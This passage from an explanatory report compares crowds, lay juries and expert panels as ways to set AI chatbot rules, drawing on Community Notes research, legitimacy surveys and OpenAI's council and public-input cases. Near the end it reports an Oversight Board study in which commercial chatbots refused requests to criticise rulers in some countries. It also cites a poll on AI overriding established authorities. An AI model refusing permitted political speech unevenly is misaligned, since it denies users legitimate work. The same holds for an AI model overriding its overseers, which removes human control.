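Replacing professional fact-checkers with a crowd may reduce the supply of fact-checks that the crowd itself relies on. Meta was one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations in 2024, and in January 2025 it announced that it would end its partnership with them in the United States in favour of community notes. In a survey that Stewart and colleagues cite, 30 per cent of fact-checking organisations expected to produce less as a result and 8 per cent thought they might close. The loss would affect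 volunteers most in languages that have only one certified fact-checker.

### Weak points in the formula

In September 2026, Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the formula's single left-right line is enough to describe how raters disagree. They hid 2 per cent of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones. Adding a second viewpoint factor reduced the prediction error by a further 6.0 per cent, while a third reduced it by only 0.3 per cent.

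They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. To check that this factor was not just a by-product of particular topics, they estimated raters' positions without using notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of those notes. For both topics, the second factor improved the predictions more than the first did. This test shows that raters differ in a second, lasting way, but it does not prove that the difference is about trust.

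The second divide is closely linked to which notes appear. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had shown 71.5 per cent of those that divided raters least on the second factor, and only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. The most divisive notes also had low helpfulness scores in the two-factor model, so switching to that model would not get them shown under X's present rule.

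X would have to decide how much agreement to require. Fewer notes would pass if they needed approval across both divides than if either one were enough. A company consulting the public about medical answers would face the same choice. A rule that sends people to official health advice might win support across political parties, while people who trust health agencies and people who don't still disagree about it.

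Another weakness is that raters can undo an agreement after it forms. In their 2026 study of disappearing notes, Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings rose sharply once a note became public. Contributors with views similar to the writer's tended to add support, while those with opposing views added negative ratings. The researchers conclude that this polarisation, especially among opponents, played a substantial part in removing notes. Notes on health, on politics and on posts by influential accounts were the most likely to disappear. Some of these removals may have been justified, because later raters can spot errors that earlier ones missed.

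Raters could also block notes deliberately. Wack and colleagues describe simulations by Truong and colleagues (2025) in which coordinated raters making up 5 to 20 per cent of the total could completely suppress helpful notes on targeted content. That range is plausible given the formula. In the simplified model, about a fifth of one side can block a note, which is about a tenth of all raters if the two sides are equal in size. Even without coordination, more than 40 per cent of helpful notes failed to appear in the simulations under assumptions meant to be realistic.

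A simulation can show that an attack would work, but not how often people try it. X has also added defences, including a check against ratings it requested from contributors. The incentive to attack would probably be greater if the ratings trained a chatbot, because a successful campaign could then affect the answers millions of people receive, rather than a note on a single post.

### How far experts agree

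Fact-checkers from different organisations usually reach the same verdict, according to Chuai and colleagues' 2026 study. The reviewers in the *JAMA* study seem to have agreed just as well on medical questions. Before resolving their disagreements, they gave the same verdict on the accuracy of 96 per cent of the notes and on the credibility of the sources for 87 per cent.

The figure of 96 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because almost all the notes were accurate. Two people who each marked 97 per cent of notes as accurate at random would agree about 94 per cent of the time. A common way to correct for this is to calculate

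κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which gives about (0.96 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.94), or roughly 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The result is very imprecise, since it depends on only about eight disputed notes, and it doesn't make the reviewers unreliable. It does mean that a high percentage of agreement on easy cases says little about how experts would handle hard ones.

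Clinicians who grade chatbot answers face harder cases. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had agreement scores below 0.3, even with a shared rubric. On HealthBench, verdicts depended very little on which physician gave them, but the physicians were judging whether an answer met a specific criterion. Experts seem to agree more when someone has already decided what counts as a good answer.

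A company can make expert scores more stable by averaging several of them. If ρ is the agreement between single experts, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k experts as

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.2, the average of three experts has a reliability of 0.43 and the average of ten has 0.71. Averaging works well when experts differ because of haste or oversight, but the psychiatrists differed because they had different priorities. Averaging many such experts would produce a stable score for a compromise that none of them may support, and the score would shift if the company recruited more experts with the same priorities. The company would learn more from the experts' reasons than from their average score.

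### From facts to values

Most of the evidence in favour of crowds comes from questions with a right answer, such as whether a video is old or whether a vaccine study found an effect. Community Notes also discourages other kinds of question. For instance, before AI writers can publish notes, they must pass a check by a model that predicts whether raters will see a note as addressing the post's claims without adding opinion. X's hundreds of millions of ratings therefore contain little direct information about how people would settle a conflict of values.

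Rules for a chatbot often involve conflicts over questions such as how much risk of a mistaken self-diagnosis to accept. Researchers have no set of correct answers to these questions.

Agreement between opponents means different things on questions of fact and questions of value. On a factual question, people with opposite biases tend to make opposite mistakes, so when they agree, the most likely explanation is often that the claim is true. On a question of value, their agreement shows that a rule is widely acceptable. A rule that lets a chatbot name a likely diagnosis might still be unfair to people with rare illnesses, even if 90 per cent of people on both sides approve of it. Agreement among experts has the same limit, since physicians may share professional values that their patients do not.

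A company can still test whether a judgment about values is repeatable. It could put the same question to two random samples of the public, or to two panels that do not confer, and compare the rules they choose. Several of OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions changed from one day to the next, so the company should also repeat the exercise after a few weeks. If the second group reversed the rule on naming diagnoses, the first result would have depended heavily on who took part and when.

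## Whose decisions the public accepts as legitimate

Any rule on whether a chatbot may name a likely diagnosis will displease some users, but they may still accept it if they see the body that made it as legitimate. Supporters of crowds expect the public to trust ordinary people like themselves, while supporters of panels expect it to trust professionals. Researchers have tested both predictions in survey experiments, though mostly with decisions about social media posts, not AI models.

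### Experts against a jury of users

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) studied four ways of deciding whether Facebook should remove a post. In their experiment, 93 American Facebook users each judged four decisions that supposedly came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of users. The researchers used nine posts that people strongly disagreed about and picked each outcome at random.

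After each decision, participants answered five questions on a five-point scale, including whether they trusted the process, whether it could be fair and whether it should have the authority to decide. The answers add up to a score with a 20-point range. The expert panel scored 1.7 points higher than the jury and 1.8 points higher than the algorithm. It also scored 1.0 point higher than contractors, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that juries would score higher than experts because juries represent the community.

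Many participants said they valued the experts' training. Thirty per cent worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 per cent worried that nobody would vet the jurors properly. Few gave independence from Facebook as a reason for trusting either body, although that is one of the main things an outside body is supposed to offer.

Agreeing with the outcome mattered more than who had decided it. Each one-step increase in agreement on a five-point scale raised the score by nearly 1.9 points, more than replacing the jury with experts did. The difference between the two ends of the scale was about 7.4 points. Some of this effect was built into the score, since one of its five questions asked how satisfied participants were with the handling of the decision, but the researchers found a consistent pattern when they analysed the questions separately.

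Disagreeing with a decision lowered the score by about the same amount whether experts or another body had made it. A panel of physicians might therefore start with an advantage and still lose the support of a user who is angry that the chatbot won't name a diagnosis.

Political affiliation was related to the scores overall, but no two groups differed by a statistically significant amount. With 93 participants, the experiment could detect only fairly large effects.

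### Designing a jury that people accept

Pan and colleagues described each process only briefly. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, tested which features of a jury make people accept it. In the summer of 2023 they surveyed 3,000 Americans, matched to the national population, and told them to suppose they disagreed with one of the jury's decisions. Legitimacy matters most in this case, because people have little reason to question a body that gives them what they want.

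Each participant rated 20 bodies that might decide whether posts were harmfully misleading, answering five similar questions about each on a scale from 1 to 7. Expert panels always had three members. Lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, and in some, every juror had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Some bodies discussed the posts, while in others the members judged alone.

| Who decides | Average rating |
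|---|---|
| Domain experts, with discussion | 4.33 |
| Representative lay jury: 30 members, tested, with discussion | 4.21 |
| Domain experts | 4.17 |
| Politically balanced lay jury: 30 members, tested, with discussion | 4.15 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay jury: 3 members | 3.61 |
| Representative lay jury: 3 members | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users: 3 members | 3.15 |
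| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Experts easily beat the basic lay juries on perceived legitimacy, but those juries had only three members, who were untested and did not talk to one another. The expert panels also had three members. Increasing the juries to 30 people, testing the jurors and letting them talk closed most of the gap. Increasing them further to 3,000 people did not make them seem more legitimate. When participants had to choose between two bodies, the best representative jury and domain experts with discussion were effectively tied, chosen 67.6 and 66.1 per cent of the time respectively.

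In the survey, people considered decisions by the head of the company no more legitimate than a coin flip. That should worry AI companies, which settle most questions about their chatbots themselves. But the survey used Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg as its example, and people might think better of a policy team that publishes its reasons than of one famous executive.

Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated the basic expert panels above the basic lay juries. But Republicans preferred the best lay juries to experts who discussed the posts, while Democrats preferred the experts and independents rated the two about equally (4.01 and 3.98). All three groups gave lay juries similar ratings, so most of the partisan difference came from Republicans' lower opinion of experts.

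Republicans generally rated lay juries higher when the jurors had passed a test, so they did not seem to object to knowledge itself. Martel and colleagues suggest that Republicans distrust the people who hold expert positions, perhaps because they suspect political bias. A company that wanted the highest approval from its least satisfied group, as under max-min agreement, would therefore do better with a well-designed lay jury than with an expert panel.

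The results are unfavourable to Community Notes, because its raters are users of the platform, the least accepted kind of lay jury, and they rate without discussion. In its favour, the bridging formula gives the two political camps similar weight, and politically balanced juries did better than juries of users. Martel and colleagues did not ask about a bridging formula, which may be hard to explain in a survey. Their results suggest that a company using a crowd would gain more acceptance by selecting people to represent the population and letting them discuss the issues than by adding thousands of volunteers.

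### Do people trust the note or its author?

Participants in these experiments judged who should decide, without seeing any explanation of a decision. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) tested the effect of adding an explanation in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw no fact-checks. For the others, each misleading post carried a short flag from expert fact-checkers, a short flag from community fact-checkers, or a real community note explaining what was wrong.

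On a scale from 0 to 1, participants gave the notes an average trust rating of 0.63, compared with 0.59 for expert flags and 0.57 for community flags. It would be easy to conclude that people trust their peers more than experts, but the two flags point the other way. After adjusting for differences between people and posts, the researchers estimated that

- attributing a flag to the community instead of experts lowered trust by 1.3 percentage points
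- replacing an expert flag with a community note raised it by 4.8 points.

The explanation must therefore have added about 6.1 points, more than enough to offset the small penalty for its source. If the two effects add up, an explanation written by experts would do slightly better than a community note. Drolsbach and colleagues did not test expert-written explanations, as *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) also points out.

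Biden and Trump supporters both trusted notes more than flags, but Biden supporters rated notes higher (0.68 versus 0.58). For Trump supporters, the gain from notes over expert flags was smallest (2.3 points) when the misleading post suited their politics. This resembles Pan and colleagues' finding, since a correction is least welcome to someone who agrees with the post.

Raters with diverse viewpoints had already approved the notes in the experiment, so the figures measure trust in the small share of notes that X shows. An AI company could apply the main lesson without setting up a crowdsourced system. If a chatbot declines to name a diagnosis, a sentence explaining why may build more trust than one that says physicians approved the rule.

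AI notes got good ratings in Li and Bakker's field test, even though people in the jury experiments gave algorithms low marks. This is another sign that the source matters less than the content. The findings are compatible because people on X still decide which notes appear. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, some of the participants who trusted the algorithm most did so on condition that people could check or overturn its decisions.

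### Which voting methods feel fair

A body of ordinary people also needs a way to vote. Inclusive.AI, another of OpenAI's grant projects, compared voting methods for decisions about AI models, so its evidence is more relevant here than the studies of posts. For *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (2026), Sharma, Potter and colleagues asked 177 people how an image generator should respond to the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO", which tends to produce a female nurse and a male CEO. (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that votes on decisions through software on a blockchain.) The participants were people from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Nigeria, and blind people in the United States.

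Participants discussed the issue with an AI system, then divided voting tokens among four options, such as keeping the current model or using more information about the user. The researchers randomly varied the voting method and how tokens were distributed. Some participants used weighted voting, in which every token counts as a vote, and others used quadratic voting, in which v votes for an option require v² tokens. In some groups everyone had the same number of tokens, while in others a fifth of the participants held 80 per cent of them.

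Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of people with the most tokens. Suppose two people have 400 tokens each, eight have 25 each, and each person spends all their tokens on one option. Under weighted voting, the two cast 800 of the 1,000 votes. Under quadratic voting, they get 20 votes each and the others get 5 each, so the two cast 40 of the 80 votes. Their share falls from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, still far more than the 20 per cent they would have under an equal vote.

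Participants rated quadratic voting 0.39 points higher on fairness, on a five-point scale, but lower on participatory democracy (by 0.22 points) and civil liberties (by 0.20). The researchers compared many measures, so chance could explain some of these differences. Dividing tokens equally had a larger effect on one measure. It reduced by almost a point the worry that the distribution of power would lead to unexpected outcomes.

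In January 2024 OpenAI reported from the project's early results that people see a method as more democratic and fair if it shows how strongly they feel and gives everyone an equal say. The later results support the claim about equal say better than the claim about strength of feeling.

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) had 114 American users of generative AI discuss how a model should describe a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Average satisfaction was similar across all four systems tested, from 3.89 to 4.17 out of 5, and was highest in a group where a fifth of the members held 80 per cent of the tokens. Each person used only one system and did not know which one it was, so people could be quite content with an unequal process when they had nothing to compare it with.

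Ten journalists the team interviewed wanted the model to capture the emotion and drama of the debate. The users cared more about facts and neutrality, and "provide more specific facts" received the most tokens under every voting system. A panel of journalists might therefore start with more trust than a jury and then lose it by adopting a rule that most users did not want.

### Who should set rules for AI?

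Opinion polls cover AI directly, but in broader terms. In May 2026, 54 per cent of registered American voters thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51 per cent thought the federal government should, and 39 per cent thought state governments should, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The gap between industry and the federal government is within the margin of error, and voters could name more than one.

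Americans polled in September said companies and government should manage AI together, and they tended to doubt that companies would act responsibly on their own (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). But two-thirds of Americans in a May survey also thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

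By February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The president was a Republican, so the change may reflect who was running the government more than views about how well governments regulate.

Polls find strong public support for outside experts on questions of safety. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 per cent of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 per cent would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), from the campaign group Public Citizen, cites a September 2025 Gallup survey in which 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI products. These answers support experts as testers,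 but people who want a specialist to check whether a model is dangerous may not want one to decide how it should discuss abortion.

The word "responsibility" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either blame or control. In Canada, 56 per cent of people held AI companies primarily responsible when chatbots harm young people, and only 8 per cent blamed government, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*. Yet 69 per cent wanted stricter regulation of how chatbots interact with young people. Some of the American voters who gave the industry a great deal of responsibility may likewise have meant that companies should answer for their products rather than write their own rules.

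### What acceptance in a survey can show

The jury experiments provide fairly good evidence about first impressions. They show that Americans do not automatically prefer decisions made by ordinary users, and that a company can make a lay body more acceptable through its design. They cannot show how people would feel after living with a body's decisions for a year, because participants in Martel and colleagues' survey saw no decisions and Pan and colleagues' participants saw only four.

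It is also uncertain how far the results apply to AI models. A moderation jury decides what happens to somebody else's post, while a rule about diagnosis changes the answer a user receives in private. Physicians' training is relevant to a question about dizziness, which could make an expert panel more acceptable there than on Facebook. On political or religious questions, people may not agree that anyone is an expert. A company could test this by attributing the same chatbot rule to its staff, a panel of physicians, a crowd of users or a representative jury, and asking people who dislike the rule whether they accept it.

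People can approve of a result without accepting the body that produced it as legitimate. The near-unanimous votes for mental health objectives that the public and experts wrote together show that participants liked those objectives, but not that they would accept a later set they disliked.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could lack perceived legitimacy. In his view, procedures such as Meta's Oversight Board can make how a company applies its rules more acceptable without justifying why the company should hold so much power. He proposes that institutions a political community already recognises help set the rules, that ordinary people be given reasons they can follow, and that they have a right to appeal to an impartial reviewer. The experiment with notes and flags gives some support to his proposal about reasons. The jury experiments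 did not test a right of appeal.

On Estlund's account, authority depends on what people could reasonably accept, not on how they answer a survey, so even complete public acceptance would not settle whether a body ought to decide. The public appears to make a similar distinction between deciding well and having the right to decide. In the Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations run by CIP, 58 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but only 28 per cent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated that the outcome would be better.

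## Whether companies act on the input they receive

Public acceptance of an advisory body does not oblige a company to follow its advice. A company can consult a trusted panel and change nothing, or survey a thousand people and change very little. It can also do what its advisers want for its own reasons, which makes their influence hard to prove. The most useful cases for judging influence are those where outsiders can see what the company asked, what advice it got, what it did next, and what other pressures favored the same decision.

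In two cases at OpenAI, one with a panel and one with the public, the input touched on whether ChatGPT should write erotica for adults. The panel and the public leaned in opposite directions.

### The well-being council and "adult mode"

In 2025 OpenAI gathered specialists to advise it on how chatbots affect people's emotions and mental health, but they never had the power to stop a product. Before naming the members, OpenAI said they would advise on product, research and policy decisions, and that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". On 14 October, in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI introduced members with backgrounds in psychology, child development, paediatrics and computing, and repeated that it was responsible for its own decisions.

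By OpenAI's account, the experts influenced details. When the company was building parental controls, it asked individual members which controls to build first and how to alert parents if a teenager seemed to be in distress. Their feedback shaped the tone of the alerts. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was also working with the council and its physician network on a "trusted contact" feature for adult users. In both cases, OpenAI wanted help with a product it had chosen to build.

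Adult mode was a harder test, because the experts opposed the product itself. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that when critics objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared its approach to age limits on films.

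OpenAI told council members it was going ahead despite their strong reservations, according to a later Wall Street Journal report that also ran in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. When they met the company's representatives in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed the plan. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors could find ways to access it. One member pointed to users who had taken their own lives after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

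The Decoder calls this a unanimous vote. The Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, describes a meeting at which everyone objected but does not mention a vote. OpenAI would have had no duty to follow the council even after a formal vote.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's "adult mode", which it had planned for the first quarter. A spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as improving the model's intelligence and personality, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. The spokesperson also said OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults".

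The Journal's sources said that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages at one point classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have given as many as 12 million of them access to erotic chats.

Later in March OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Some employees had questioned whether the product suited OpenAI's mission, and investors had doubted that the commercial gain was worth the risk to the company's reputation. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that OpenAI also had trouble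 training models that had previously avoided erotic content.

The council may not have caused OpenAI to shelve erotic ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) credits advisers alongside staff and investors. But OpenAI kept planning to launch after the January meeting, and it had several other reasons when it changed course. Its own staff had already identified compulsive use and emotional over-reliance as risks, so the company would have known about them without the council.

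The council may still have had some influence. Its objections may have strengthened the position of worried employees, and they became public shortly before OpenAI shelved the feature, when investors were already worried about the company's reputation. The reports show that the experts opposed the plan, that OpenAI meant to proceed anyway, and that it later stopped for reasons that overlapped with theirs, but they do not show that the experts changed the company's mind.

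OpenAI has not permanently ruled out erotica. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions remained in place. If OpenAI revives the plan, the council will have no more power to stop it than it had in January.

### What the public survey changed

OpenAI had asked the public about some of the same issues before it formed the council. In February 2025 it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and said early results had directly informed some changes to its Model Spec. It published the results of another survey that August.

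The August survey involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained the ranking, and scored criteria for a good answer. They could also add their own criteria.

Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might differ and had a model write answers reflecting different opinions. According to *CoVal*, a later analysis by the OpenAI team (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the prompts came from principles in the February 2025 Model Spec, including its rules on erotica and targeted political manipulation. Participants could therefore react to the existing rules in practice, but had little chance to raise subjects the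 rules left out.

To compare people's choices with its rules, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the Model Spec and ranks the same four answers according to it. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time on average. One way to measure such agreement is to compare the answers in pairs. Four answers form six pairs, so if a participant ranks them A, B, C, D and the ranker ranks them B, A, C, D, the two agree on five of the six pairs, or 83 per cent. A random ranking would agree on half the pairs on average.

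The 80 per cent figure is encouraging for OpenAI, but it measures agreement between people's choices and one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, not how much of the Spec the public approved. OpenAI acknowledges that different models could interpret a vague rule differently, and that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced the ranker. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training.

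Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly about what a chatbot may say: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these gaps into proposals in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

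The researcher noticed things the automated system missed. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But no researcher can read millions of responses closely, so OpenAI would have to rely more on automation if it consulted many more people.

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants could not have seen. OpenAI separated clarifications, which fit the existing principles, from changes to the principles themselves. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority.

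Two summaries of the results, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the main decisions:

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content aimed at a broad audience | Adopted | The existing wording was ambiguous |
| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
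| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | In line with OpenAI's aims, but safeguards needed more work |

The change OpenAI adopted was modest. The old text already allowed general persuasive political content, as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group for manipulative purposes. The new text kept that condition and made clear that the permission applied to any topic, politician or party. A user who asked for a leaflet criticising a particular candidate would have had a stronger case under the new wording, but OpenAI had not given up a principle. It did not adopt either of the larger changes that participants favoured.

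OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. Someone comparing four answers to one prompt may reasonably prefer the most persuasive and personal one, but such content becomes dangerous when a campaign requests a million versions, each aimed at a different voter. The survey did not ask participants to consider that use, and OpenAI notes that they judged each behaviour in isolation.

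Instead of resolving the problem internally, OpenAI could have explained the risk of mass targeting to a few hundred of the participants and asked whether they still wanted the change. If most had changed their minds, OpenAI could have refused the change with their support. If they had not, it would have learned that the disagreement was about values, not missing information. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with participants, even the ones it adopted.

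OpenAI's handling of erotica shows how much discretion it had in responding to the survey. A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for adults, and two months after the results came out, Altman announced that OpenAI would allow it. But the survey supported a plan the company already had. OpenAI had said since 2024 that it was exploring how to allow such material, and according to the Journal, Altman had also suggested that it would increase growth and revenue.

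The public and the council were in effect answering different questions. Participants said what they thought a chatbot should do for an adult who asked, while the council considered what might happen to vulnerable users and to children who got past the age check. OpenAI gave this example when it listed its survey's limits, saying that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. A process that combined the two could have asked the public whether it still supported erotica after hearing the experts' concerns. Instead, OpenAI could cite public support when it announced the feature and expert concerns if it dropped the feature, and neither group could hold the company to a decision.

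### A second use of the survey

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers returned to the survey data. Hitzig and colleagues turned the criteria that people had scored and written into a rubric for each of 986 prompts. Participants had rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). When an answer meets a criterion in the full version of the rubric, it earns

average rating × n^(1/4),

where n is the number of people who rated the criterion. The researchers then divide the total by the highest score an answer could achieve. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but only gradually. A criterion that 16 people rated +5 on average contributes 10 points before this last step, while one that a single person rated +5 contributes 5.

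Participants saw the ready-made criteria but not the ones other participants wrote, so each participant-written criterion has only one rating. It therefore counts for about half as much as a ready-made criterion that 16 people liked equally well. Asking a second group to rate the new criteria would fix this and show which ones other people share.

To test the rubrics, the researchers had 982 people, 685 of them from the original survey, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three-quarters of pairs. The scores therefore predict what the group prefers better than what any one member wants, and a company would need to know the group's preference to set a default.

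Hitzig and colleagues released the rubrics as a tool for studying disagreement and diagnosing models' behaviour, and stressed that the rubrics represent participants' views, not OpenAI's. A developer could use them to test or train a chatbot. Publishing the rubrics lets others measure the gap between a model's behaviour and the views of the people surveyed, but does not oblige OpenAI to close it.

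The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a commitment that humanity should control how AI behaviour is shaped (OpenAI, 2025). In March 2026, OpenAI described collective alignment, its public input programme, as one way to help achieve this. Employees still approve the final text, so the public's "control" is limited to influencing their decision.

### Google and Axon

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise on ethical questions about AI, such as facial recognition. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. The employees had no formal role in the council, but their protest led the company to dissolve it a little over a week after announcing it. The council had not met, so Google had no advice from it to act on.

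Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board with a longer record. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so at that time. In 2022 the company asked about a limited trial of Taser-armed drones for police, and the board voted eight to four against it. Soon afterwards, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Within days, nine board members resigned and Axon paused the project.

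The Axon board's vote did not stop the announcement, but the public reaction, including the resignations, gave the company a reason to pause. Experts can resign only once, however, and their departure leaves the company without the people most likely to object next time. Resignation also works best when the company wants the experts' names as a sign of good faith, because it loses that sign when they leave.

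### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, has firmer powers. Meta has committed to carrying out the board's rulings on individual posts, such as an order to restore a post Meta removed, unless doing so would break the law. The board can only recommend changes to general policy, but Meta has promised to respond publicly to its recommendations.

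Even a binding ruling can leave much of the decision to the company. In May 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected to its indefinite length, and gave the company six months to choose and explain a clear penalty. Facebook chose a suspension of at least two years.

The board has no comparable power over AI models. In July 2026 it published a study of ten commercial models, including ones from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the study. The board gave the models seven tasks involving political criticism, such as writing a pamphlet or limerick. The requests came from a user in Australia. The models were much more likely to criticise authorities in places such as Chile, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such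 criticism, such as China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. For instance, Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against King Charles III but not against Thailand's king.

The board could not determine why. It suggested that the models might have absorbed bias from their training data, or that companies might have weighed the legal risks. It urged developers to examine how their models affect human rights and to reduce the harm.

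If Meta removed a Facebook user's pamphlet about the Thai king, its Oversight Board could order the company to restore it. The board has no such power when Meta's chatbot refuses to write the same pamphlet, though it can publish a report. The refusal may affect more people than the removal, since it applies to everyone who asks, but there is no post to restore. To give the board similar power over chatbots, Meta would have to let it rule on the instruction or training that produced the refusal.

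### X and control of the rules

Community Notes raters can get a note shown even under a post by X's owner, Elon Musk. OpenAI's council and survey participants had no comparable power, because OpenAI's staff had to approve every suggestion they made.

X's staff can change the rules without a vote by contributors, as they did when they adopted the bridging formula. Many of their changes probably improved the system, but a change that suited the owner would not need a vote either.

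Musk regards Community Notes as his to correct. In February 2025, during an argument over polls on the popularity of Ukraine's president, he wrote that governments and traditional media were increasingly gaming the system and that he was working to fix it. His statement shows that one person could declare the crowd's results faulty and promise to change them. It does not prove that he wanted to protect his own opinions, since manipulation is a real problem.

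The public code and data provide some protection against secret interference. If X overrode the formula to hide an inconvenient note, researchers could rerun the published code and notice that the result did not match. But they could not stop X from changing the formula openly or releasing less data.

Musk's control over the chatbot Grok is more direct. In June 2025, after Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, Musk called the answer false and said he was working on it. Community Notes contributors had no say in how the company responded. The same firm now runs both Grok and the Community Writer, an AI system that drafts about half of the notes displayed. Contributors can reject any note the Community Writer drafts, but not an answer Grok gives in a private conversation.

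### When input has an effect

Public input had the clearest effect where the company had agreed in advance to let outsiders decide, as Meta did for individual posts and X did for individual notes. These decisions are small and frequent, and a mistake in any one of them does the company little harm. Neither company has given outsiders the same power over a chatbot's behaviour, where a single rule can affect millions of conversations and a large share of revenue.

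When a body could only advise, companies most readily took its advice on how to do things they already wanted to do. OpenAI's experts improved the wording of alerts to parents, and its survey participants helped clarify a rule on political content. Such advice can be valuable, since a badly worded alert could frighten a family or make a teenager hide a problem. But the fact that OpenAI took this advice is weak evidence that it would accept advice to abandon a product.

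Timing probably matters as well. OpenAI consulted experts on parental controls while it was still designing them. But Altman had publicly announced the erotica feature before the January meeting, so taking the council's advice would have meant publicly reversing course. Companies can still disregard early advice. At Axon, the board gave its advice before the announcement, and the chief executive went ahead anyway.

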